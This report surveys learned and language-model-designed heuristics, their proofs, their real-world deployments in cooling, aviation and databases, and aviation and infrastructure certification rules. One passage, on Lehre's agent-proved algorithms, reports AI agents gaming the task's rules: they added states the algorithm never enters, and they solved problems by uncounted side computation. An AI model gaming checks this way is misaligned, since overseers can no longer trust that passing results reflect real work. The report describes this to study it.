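
Searches such as FunSearch usually score a program on typical or random problems, so they favour programs with a good average. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, present Robusta, a system that concentrates on the bad cases. They started from demand pinning, the hand-written rule for traffic engineering. Robusta then works as follows:

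1. The analysis tool MetaOpt finds traffic demands for which the rule does badly, and a related tool groups them into regions with a common cause.
2. Robusta compares the rule's choices with the optimal ones. A language model turns the differences into suggestions for improvement.
3. The language model writes a specialised rule for each region, and Robusta tests it on the bad cases.

In one region, a few large demands shared bottlenecks with many small ones. Demand pinning allocated capacity to the small demands first, which left too little for the large ones. The specialised rule served the largest demands first.

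The team compared Robusta with FunSearch on 1,500 unseen problems on a 20-node network. The largest shortfall of Robusta's rules was 0.5% of the original rule's largest shortfall, compared with 14% for FunSearch's. Robusta's rules ran about as fast as demand pinning. The team also applied a heuristic designed on a smaller network, unchanged, to a 196-node network, where it reduced the worst gap from 46% to 27%.

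These worst-case figures come from tests. MetaOpt works from equations, which exist for demand pinning, but Karimi and colleagues found that language models could not reliably write them for the new code. The team therefore tested the new rules on problems where the old one performed badly. A new rule may have different weaknesses that these problems would not reveal. An operator who replaced demand pinning with Robusta's code would probably get better performance but lose a proved limit on the worst gap, even though both rules are readable.

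As the heuristics change, *RAISE* (2026) looks for new problems on which they perform badly. It then selects the heuristic with the best average result on those problems. In principle it should select the one with the best result on its worst case, but this made the search unstable because a single unusual problem could decide the outcome. With the average, a heuristic can still be selected despite one terrible result if it does well on the rest.

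Readable code also helps researchers who study the weaknesses of existing heuristics. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) uses FunSearch to write short programs that generate inputs on which a heuristic performs badly. Experts can see the pattern in such a program and extend it. For a heuristic for Lovász's gasoline problem, a puzzle about fuel supplies, the worst known ratio to the optimum was 2. FunSearch found an input with a ratio of 3.05, and experts improved its program to reach 4.65. Like REGUARD's results, these are only lower bounds on the worst case.

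### Heuristics that come with proofs

A language model can also write a proof along with the code. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) applies this to planning, the task of finding the shortest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The standard method, A* search, explores possible situations in order of the steps taken so far plus an estimate of the steps still needed. If the estimate is never too high, the plan that A* returns is the shortest. If the estimate is too high for some situation, A* may miss the shortest plan, just as branch and bound can miss the best solution when a learned lower bound is wrong.

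In one family of problems, a lift has to take passengers to their floors. LeanPlan's estimate of the remaining actions is

2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number on board, and F is the number of other floors where somebody still has to get on or off. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger is waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 5, and another is waiting on floor 5 to go to floor 3. The estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan has seven actions, because the lift has to visit floor 3 twice.

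The proof that this estimate is never too high looks at one action at a time:

- When a passenger gets on, W falls by 1 and R rises by 1, so the estimate falls by 1.
- When a passenger gets off, R falls by 1, and so does the estimate.
- When the lift moves, it reaches at most one of the floors counted in F, so the estimate falls by at most 1.

The estimate is zero once everybody has arrived. Since no action lowers it by more than 1, an estimate of 6 means at least six actions remain.

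An AI agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote estimates and proofs for all 13 families of problems in the study. Each family took 70 minutes and cost $17 on average. The proofs are in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs, so users don't have to trust the agent. A separate program rejects any submission that skips part of a proof or adds assumptions to Lean.

Even with its guarantee, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test problems within five minutes each, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading conventional planner. More than half of this lead came from one family of problems, and Scorpion solved more problems in five other families. The proofs cover problems of any size, including test problems with up to 57 times as many objects as the training examples.

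Each proof depends on assumptions about the problem, for example that no two blocks rest directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it starts, and it refused three of the 1,170 problems. One check also exposed a mistake in a competition's training data, where a floor tile was both occupied and empty. But the proofs do not limit how long a search takes, and LeanPlan failed to solve 822 problems. They also do not cover Lean's compiler or the program that reads the problem description. If the description is wrong, a plan that is optimal for it may be bad in practice.

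In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had AI agents prove how fast their algorithms are. The algorithms search for the best solution by proposing candidates and receiving a score for each. In one problem, n points form a ring in a hidden order, and the aim is to select as many as possible without selecting two neighbours. A standard evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the improvements, needs a number of candidates that grows exponentially with n. The agent devised a method that submits points in pairs to identify neighbours, works its way around the ring, and then selects every other point. Lean verified the proof that this method's expected number of candidates grows only in proportion to n².

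Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 produced a complete proof, but some of the proved limits on running time were very loose. In one problem, the algorithm must find a hidden string of n bits from scores that depend on how many bits match. The agent proved a limit proportional to n³ for an algorithm whose true time is at most proportional to n log n. For 1,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, that is a billion guesses instead of about 7,000.

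Agents can also exploit gaps in what they have to prove. Lehre required each algorithm to differ from pure random guessing in at least one of its internal states. An early version of the rule did not require that the algorithm could reach that state, so a model could satisfy it by adding states that the algorithm never enters. In two of the completed runs, the agent used its guesses to learn the whole problem and then solved it exactly by separate computation. Lehre's measure of speed counts only guesses, so this computation did not affect the measured speed, however long it might take.

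Pereira et al. and Lehre both studied problems with an exact mathematical description. To prove a similar limit for Borg's formula, someone would first have to specify which jobs can arrive, how long they stay and what counts as wasted capacity. These details affect what can be proved, since even first-fit's ratio of 1.7 no longer holds when items can leave as well as arrive.

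## Where do learned heuristics run today, and what is their record?

Few learned heuristics in use have proofs like LeanPlan's. Their operators rely mainly on tests, safeguards and experience. Experience from production, where people depend on a system every day, counts most. In a trial, the system controls real equipment, but only for a limited time and under close supervision. This record excludes simulations because they don't control real equipment.

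### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google began using neural networks to advise the people who run the cooling equipment in its data centres. Google (2016) announced that this had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), other researchers later criticised the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

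At this stage, operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned some useful habits from the advice, such as spreading the load over more machines, but following it took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the next version, which controls the cooling in several data centres directly. It repeats these steps every five minutes:

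1. The system sends readings from thousands of sensors to Google's cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards any action in which it has low confidence or that would break the operators' safety limits.
4. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.
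5. The data centre's own control system checks the action against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

Because of the second check, an error in the cloud software alone cannot let a forbidden command through. If the system does violate a safety constraint, it automatically makes a smooth transition to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the on-site rules then take over.

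This resembles a Simplex design, but a Simplex monitor acts before a violation becomes unavoidable, while the system Gamble and Gao describe fails over after a violation. They offer no proof that the system can always recover. Cooling can tolerate this better than flight can, because temperatures usually take minutes to change.

When the system took direct control, the data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before. Nine months later, the saving was about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data. Some of it may be seasonal, because energy per unit of cooling accounts for changes in how much heat the servers produce, but not for the weather. The nine months included a winter, and one operator praised the system for using cold weather to produce colder water.

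Google also limited the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety and reliability. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. There appears to be no later public account of whether Google did so or how the system has performed since 2018.

Even the type of algorithm is uncertain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning until a primary source confirms that it is not ordinary predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the system. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes its controller as an application of reinforcement learning, despite the paper's title. That controller learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a Google server floor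 within a few hours and was more efficient than the existing controllers.

### Trials in commercial buildings

Google and DeepMind later adapted the cooling system for other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar algorithm on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The algorithm replaced hand-written rules from Trane, a supplier of building controls.

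Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days, and the team excluded the first two hours after each handover. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is better evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, because the controller and the rules faced similar conditions. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, so the savings over a typical building might be larger. But the controller saved less in hot weather and at high demand, and neither trial covered a whole year.

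The controller had to respect 59 limits on its own settings, such as the range of water temperatures it could request. The software considered only settings within these limits, so it could guarantee them. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, which the controller had to predict with ten neural networks. To allow for uncertainty, it accepted a setting only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

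For example, if the limit is 45°F, the average prediction 44.5°F and the standard deviation 0.7°F, the controller rejects the setting because the sum, 45.2°F, is above the limit. This rule makes violations less likely, but it fails if all ten networks are wrong in the same way. In the trial for which the team reports these results, the controller and Trane's rules both broke some of the predicted limits, and met them about equally often.

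Luo and colleagues report that their networks learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and to ignore the settings, because Trane's rules had kept many settings the same in the historical data. The predictions still matched the records well, so an ordinary accuracy test did not reveal the fault. The team found it by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers, and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. As part of the remedy, they trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from Trane's rules.

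Building managers had never had to write down all the limits, and some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action. When that happened, or after too large a violation, control returned to Trane's rules until a person switched the learned controller back on. The team also gave up on learning how many chillers to run and used a hand-written rule instead, because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

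Sensors drifted as well. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main thermometer, which the controller used to check its 45°F limit. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F. This saves energy if the main thermometer is right, but if it is wrong, the water is 2°F too warm and no check detects the violation.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence from these buildings as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Data centres other than Google's have also tried learned cooling, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% at one production data centre. But according to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres is still at an early stage. *Artificial Intelligence for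 Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The longest record for a runtime safety system comes from fighter jets with human pilots. Auto GCAS, the system that rescued the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, predicts a crash by combining navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. It intervenes only at the last moment, and the pilot can override it.

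According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system had saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014 and was flying on more than 600 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which may be an older count. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but does not explain how it got that figure.

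Rescues are hard to count. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents between 2016 and 2021 involving another fighter, the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counts all of them as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In the 2016 incident, the system sounded an alarm and the pilot recovered without further help, so whether it was a save depends on what the pilot would have done without the alarm.

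Auto GCAS has also failed when a pilot needed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes an F-16 that lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off in South Korea in May 2023. Within half a minute, the navigation system and Auto GCAS both stopped working. The pilot could not find the horizon in cloud and ejected at 710 feet, and the aircraft was destroyed. Investigators blamed the loss of power and the weather. No learned component was involved, but the accident shows that one fault can disable both the fallback and the instruments the main controller depends on.

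The record supports putting a trusted monitor around a controller that nobody can prove safe. It provides less evidence of how often such a monitor would have to take over from a neural network, because pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake and a network might do so more often.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force tests learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16. As a first safeguard, safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time. After the first flights, DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations.

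In 2023 the AI agents flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on encounters. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. At 1,200 miles per hour, however, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, leaving a person very little time to notice a mistake and react.

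Later flights, all of them trials, gave the agents harder tasks. In late 2025 the X-62A's AI evaded a simulated missile without the pilot's help, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents using an infrared sensor intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights in April 2026. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control.

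An automatic safety filter has flown on the X-62A too, but with a human pilot in place of the AI. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it over five flights in September 2024. The filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level U-turn, and finds h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

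The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup command would have a weight of 5% at a margin of 300 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% at zero.

The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter had capped the commanded g-force correctly, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The safety proof applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point flying without wind.

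### Code from AlphaEvolve

Besides Borg's scoring formula, AlphaEvolve has produced a heuristic now used in Spanner, one of Google's databases. Spanner periodically merges its files, which means writing the same data again, and the heuristic controls these merges. Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve's version reduced the amount of data written per user request by 20%. For example, if the database used to write 10 bytes for every byte a user saved, it would now write 8.

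Google DeepMind also credits AlphaEvolve with more efficient rules for choosing what to delete from a cache. The agent did in two days what had taken people months, but the company does not say how much better the rules are or where they run.

Outside Google, the logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to plan routes for collecting goods in a warehouse, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*. Google DeepMind reports a 10.4% improvement over an already heavily optimised solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. A simple program can check that such a route visits every item, so a bad heuristic would mainly waste time.

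InfoQ points out that all the performance figures in Google's July announcement come from Google or its customers. JetBrains, another customer, says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

### Electricity grids

Most documented uses in the electricity industry do not directly control the live grid. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and unauditable outputs hold back wider use. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections.

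Some projects aim for live operation. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US government funding for tools that would help manage grids and support operators in real time. PJM, a large US grid operator, held its first summit on applying AI to its work in October 2026, where engineers exchanged ideas about what that could look like (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). AlphaEvolve's 88% success rate on AC optimal power flow came from a trained model, not from a grid in operation. Some operator may already use a learned optimiser for live dispatch, but none of these projects shows this.

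The power industry has deployed learned controllers on individual machines. The real-world deployments listed in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) include a gas-turbine controller that Siemens Energy and DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water authority, developed in 2019.

### How far to trust the record

| System | Method replaced | Safeguard | Reported result | Who reports it |
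|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling (production) | On-site rules, then operators acting on AI advice | Confidence filter, two constraint checks, return to on-site rules | 12% less energy per unit of cooling, later about 30% | Gamble and Gao, for the developer |
| Cooling in two commercial buildings (trial) | Trane's rules | Fixed and predicted limits, return to Trane's rules | 9% and 13% less energy | Luo and colleagues, the developers and Trane |
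| Auto GCAS on the F-16 (production, not learned) | None; it supervises a pilot | Pilot can override it | 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved | Lockheed Martin, a developer |
| AI dogfights on the X-62A (trial) | Human pilot | Safety pilots with a switch | Switch never used in the dogfights | Kohler, for the Air Force |
| Safety filter on the X-62A (trial, not learned) | None; it supervises a pilot | Pilot can take over | 14 of 14 tests passed, with small g-force overshoots | Singletary and colleagues, the developers |
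| Spanner's file merging (production) | Earlier heuristic | Not described | 20% less data written per request | Google DeepMind, the developer |
| FM Logistic's warehouse routes (customer use) | Earlier optimised routes | Not described | 10.4% better routing | Google DeepMind, the supplier |

Every result in the table comes from an organisation that built, supplied or operated the system. These organisations know their systems best, but they also choose the baseline and decide what to publish. Some military results are also classified. DARPA's programme manager declined for that reason to reveal who won the X-62A dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

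Failures are less visible than successes. A fighter crash leads to a public investigation, but a cooling system that returns to its old rules for an afternoon does not. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms without saying how often any of them had to act. Luo and colleagues reported most of the detailed setbacks in this record to help other teams, but they do not explain why one trial paused in August. No source here documents an operator permanently withdrawing a learned heuristic, but a company that does so has little reason to announce it.

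The trials are also too small to show that dangerous failures are rare. The X-62A team made 21 test flights. Even if none had needed the safety switch, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of needing it was below about 13% per flight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so the flights did not all test the same program. The controller in the commercial buildings also changed during its trial, because it retrained every day.

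In the best-documented successes, a conventional layer enforces the constraints. Google's on-site control system rejects forbidden settings, and Borg's formula ranks only machines that can run the job. This is some evidence that combining a learned heuristic with such a layer works. But operators may also refuse to deploy a learned heuristic in a critical system without one, in which case successes would tend to have the layer whether or not it was needed. Measuring how many accidents the layer prevents would require data on how often it intervened and what would have happened otherwise, which operators rarely publish.

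## What do certification rules demand of a learned component?

Google could decide for itself when its cooling software was safe enough to run, but a company that wants to put software in an airliner must first convince a regulator. The established rules assume that people design software to meet written requirements.

### From requirements to tested code

The main software standard in aviation is DO-178C, which regulators in the US and the European Union both accept. Developers start with requirements for the aircraft and break them down until they are detailed enough to program. They must trace the code back to requirements and test each requirement.

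Suppose an alarm must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A programmer writes one "if" statement with two conditions. A reviewer can compare the statement with the requirement, and would also notice any code that no requirement explains.

The amount of evidence depends on how much harm a failure could do.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest permitted rate on large airliners | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must exercise |
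|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No fixed figure | 26 | Requirements only |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | Nothing |

For the alarm, a single test with both conditions true runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the alarm stays silent. Level A needs three tests, one with both conditions true and two that each make a different condition false.

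IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels. A safety function that runs continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at the highest level and less than one per 100,000 hours at the lowest. These rates apply to random hardware faults. For software, the standard lists development techniques and how strongly it recommends each. For every level except the lowest, its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults.

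Neither standard requires a mathematical proof that an algorithm is correct, although developers may use proofs as evidence. Certifiers rely mostly on requirements, reviews and tests, which, like proofs, are hard to supply for a neural network.

### Where a network breaks the chain

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes the links between requirements and a learned implementation as "broken". A designer cannot derive a network's weights from the requirements or trace a weight back to one of them. The code that runs the network is less of a problem, because it does ordinary arithmetic and developers can use conventional methods to check that it matches the trained model.

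Code coverage, the share of the code that tests execute, does not help either. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that one test can achieve 100% coverage of a network. For example, running relu(x) − relu(x − 1) with x = 0.5 executes every line of its code but does not show what the output is at x = 2.

The FAA sees a similar difficulty with failure analysis, in which engineers list how each part could fail and what would happen as a result. Engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

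Readable code from a language model fits the existing rules better. The FAA holds companies responsible for showing compliance no matter how they produced their material, so reviewers could trace and test such code like any other. Engineers could turn Borg's scoring formula into a requirement and check the code against it, though they would still have to justify the formula. Unexplained constants, like those in the generated caching rule, would be harder to justify.

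The AI agent that writes the code may not need qualification, the formal approval of a development tool. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that AI tools may not require it if their outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

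### A standard still in draft

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap for neural networks. Its guideline, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, is late. In August 2025, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, SAE International and EUROCAE's briefing *ARP6983 / ED-324* gave June 2026 as the target date. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

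The draft adds a stage between the system's requirements and its code. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers have to:

1. Define what the learned component must do and the conditions in which it must do it, called its operational design domain.
2. Set quality criteria for the data, collect and prepare them, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Train the model and verify that both the model and the data meet their requirements.
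4. Show that the model still performs as well after conversion to run on the aircraft's computer.

DO-178C and its hardware counterpart then apply as usual. If a network that recommends cruising altitudes had no training data from heavily loaded flights, its developers would have to collect some or exclude such flights from the operational design domain.

The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It excludes reinforcement learning, so it does not cover controllers like the microgrid network. A second issue will cover more methods, and EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027.

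Developers also cannot use the first issue for airborne components above level C. The committee gives the technology's novelty as the reason, but the amount of testing required also supports the limit. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, the rate for level C, takes 300,000 hours without a failure. Three hundred simulators could complete that in six weeks, if they were realistic enough. Level B would take 30 million hours and level A 3 billion. Regulators do not normally assign failure rates to software, but much of the evidence for a network is statistical, so these testing limits matter more for networks than for other software.

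### What EASA and the FAA accept

EASA is starting with general rules. Its 2024 guidance introduces "learning assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until a component meets its requirements and handles new inputs. One objective is a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on data it was not trained on.

EASA acknowledges in that guidance that current technology may be unable to meet some of the objectives. It initially accepts no learned components at level A or B, and it accepts networks trained without labelled examples only at level D. A developer also cannot claim a lower level for a network by arguing that it is only one part of a larger component.

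EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present, and consulted on it until 12 August.

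The FAA starts with individual projects. For each one, it agrees with the company on suitable evidence and records the agreement in an "issue paper", which can later inform general policy. Collins Aerospace, which employs one of Bezzecchi's co-authors, used this process for a function that recommends cruising altitudes, in which a compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing.

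Collins classified the function as level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company described the network's design, its operational design domain and its training data, and supplied test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. This is a direct precedent for replacing a classical algorithm with a network, but at a level where failure has only minor effects.

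The FAA objects that ARP6983/ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the network and show that the deployed version meets them:

- how closely its output matches the expected output
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error in use
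- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

A certifier has reason to want both records of the development process and tests of the finished network. Good records can show that developers followed a careful process, but a carefully trained network can still fail badly on some inputs. Tests check for such failures more directly, though they may miss the inputs that matter.

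The FAA estimated in its roadmap that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical networks in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a 2026 report on a three-year project, concludes that certification still needs significant advances and new standards for AI.

### Certifying the filter instead

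US military aircraft have their own airworthiness criteria, in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines how an aircraft controlled by a neural network could meet them with the help of a safety filter, which changes unsafe commands as little as possible. The Air Force Research Laboratory supported the study and employed one team member, but the conclusions are not official policy.

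The usual argument for an aircraft's safety has two premises:

verified controller + verified vehicle → safe aircraft

With a filter, the argument becomes

simpler checks on the controller + verified filter + simpler checks on the vehicle → safe aircraft

The team reviewed the relevant criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook. They kept the standard methods of showing compliance where these were practical, and identified two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet with those methods.

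Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards. The filter can only partly satisfy this criterion, because it prevents only the hazards its designers have written as constraints. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft above a minimum altitude does nothing about a fuel leak. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions. The team found no such limitation in the filter's ability to satisfy this criterion.

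For both criteria, the team replaced direct verification of the network with an assurance argument, which breaks a claim such as "every command that reaches the aircraft is safe" into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. To support the claim that a barrier function is correct, for example, engineers need a mathematical derivation, a reviewed model of the aircraft, limits on disturbances such as wind, and simulations of extreme cases.

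The whole argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. Many are mathematical analyses, and others include expert reviews and simulation results. None of this evidence requires anyone to explain the network's weights.

Rowanhill and colleagues still class the network's functions as safety-critical, and the other criteria in the two sections continue to apply. They did not have time to analyse several important sections of the handbook, including two on systems and control behaviour. They propose a plan for compliance, but no certifier has yet accepted it for a particular aircraft.

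### Power grids and other infrastructure

Grid rules tend to regulate operators' results more than the design of their software. In North America, standards from the reliability organisation NERC require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and to keep it within its limits. An operator that used a learned optimiser would have the same duties.

For industrial safety systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers guidance but imposes no requirements. It discusses both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. It divides AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need extra methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known.

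The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes requirements on high-risk AI systems. These include systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or that endangers people or property if it fails.

A neural network that shuts down an overheating transformer would probably qualify as a safety component, but a job scheduler whose errors only waste capacity would not. A learned program for dispatching power is harder to classify. Its errors could overload lines, but an explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure and are not necessary for it to function. A power grid needs dispatch to function.

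Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the design and keep logs. They must also make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. For infrastructure, they assess their own compliance without mandatory outside review.

None of these duties applies yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, including those in infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Aviation is separate because the Act leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal to bring the Act's requirements into that law.

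### Should regulators certify the network or its surroundings?

Industry has long certified the safeguards around a component rather than the component itself. In a chemical plant, for example, one system controls the process and an independent one shuts it down if the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 lets designers treat the process controller as an ordinary control system, as long as they do not assume it will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours.

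This approach suits learned controllers because the proof for a Simplex monitor or a filter does not depend on how the network works. Engineers can develop the monitor and fallback to level A with existing methods, while the rules for networks only go up to level C.

But the quality of the network still matters. Suppose a plant may have at most one accident in 10 million hours. If the network causes a dangerous situation once in 100,000 hours, the monitor must not fail in more than 1 in 100 of those situations. If the network causes one every 1,000 hours, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A regulator therefore needs some evidence about the network even when the safety case rests on the monitor.

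The FAA has three questions about runtime assurance. Is the model that the monitor uses correct? How confident can anyone be in the fallback's guarantee? And if the fallback is guaranteed to be safe, why not use it all the time?

The usual reason for using a learned component is better performance. In the microgrid tests, the network took about two-thirds as long as the fallback to reach the target voltage. A company that cannot show a worthwhile gain has little reason to add a network and a monitor to a system that already works.

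Certifying the network itself makes more sense when no simple monitor can judge its output, as with a camera system that locates a runway. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* tries to build a case for such a system at level A, using three "Overarching Properties" in place of the usual objectives:

- Intent: the specified behaviour is what the users need.
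- Correctness: the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything the system does beyond its specification causes no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the hardest property to show for AI. Reviewers of ordinary code can look for functions that nobody asked for, but a network's unwanted behaviour may stay hidden until a particular input triggers it.

Certifying the system around a learned controller is more convincing today than gathering evidence about the network itself, provided the controller has known physical limits and a proven fallback. This approach often isn't available for perception, so the developer has to gather evidence about the network and keep it out of the most critical roles.

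### What happens after retraining?

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A company may use data from operation to retrain a fixed network, but each new version needs its own safety assurance before deployment. The FAA regards assurance for learning AI as a research problem and suggests that such systems may need new rules, such as recurrent certification.

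If the development environment or the computer that runs the network changes, EASA's guidance also requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid. The old approval does not carry over automatically, even if the weights are the same.

Neither agency has published a complete list of the evidence it would accept for a retrained network, but their existing demands suggest that a developer should prepare a record of exactly which data and settings produced the new version, and test results on data not already used to choose between versions. If a developer keeps retraining until a network passes the same test, a pass means less each time. The tests should cover the whole operational design domain, because fixing one weakness can make a network worse elsewhere, as happened when a fix to Sage made it worse on normal network recordings.

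Some evidence is quick to renew. Under the competition's time limits, a verifier can check the whole standard set of ACAS Xu problems in six hours. A statistical case takes much more time and hardware. The controller that cooled commercial buildings retrained every day, and if each version needed 300,000 failure-free hours, 12,500 simulators would have to run around the clock in real time to finish before the next version arrived.

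The safety proof for a monitor and fallback still holds after the network is retrained. Developers who rely on such a proof would therefore mainly have to confirm that the new network still responds in time, cannot bypass the monitor and does not trigger the fallback much more often than the old one.

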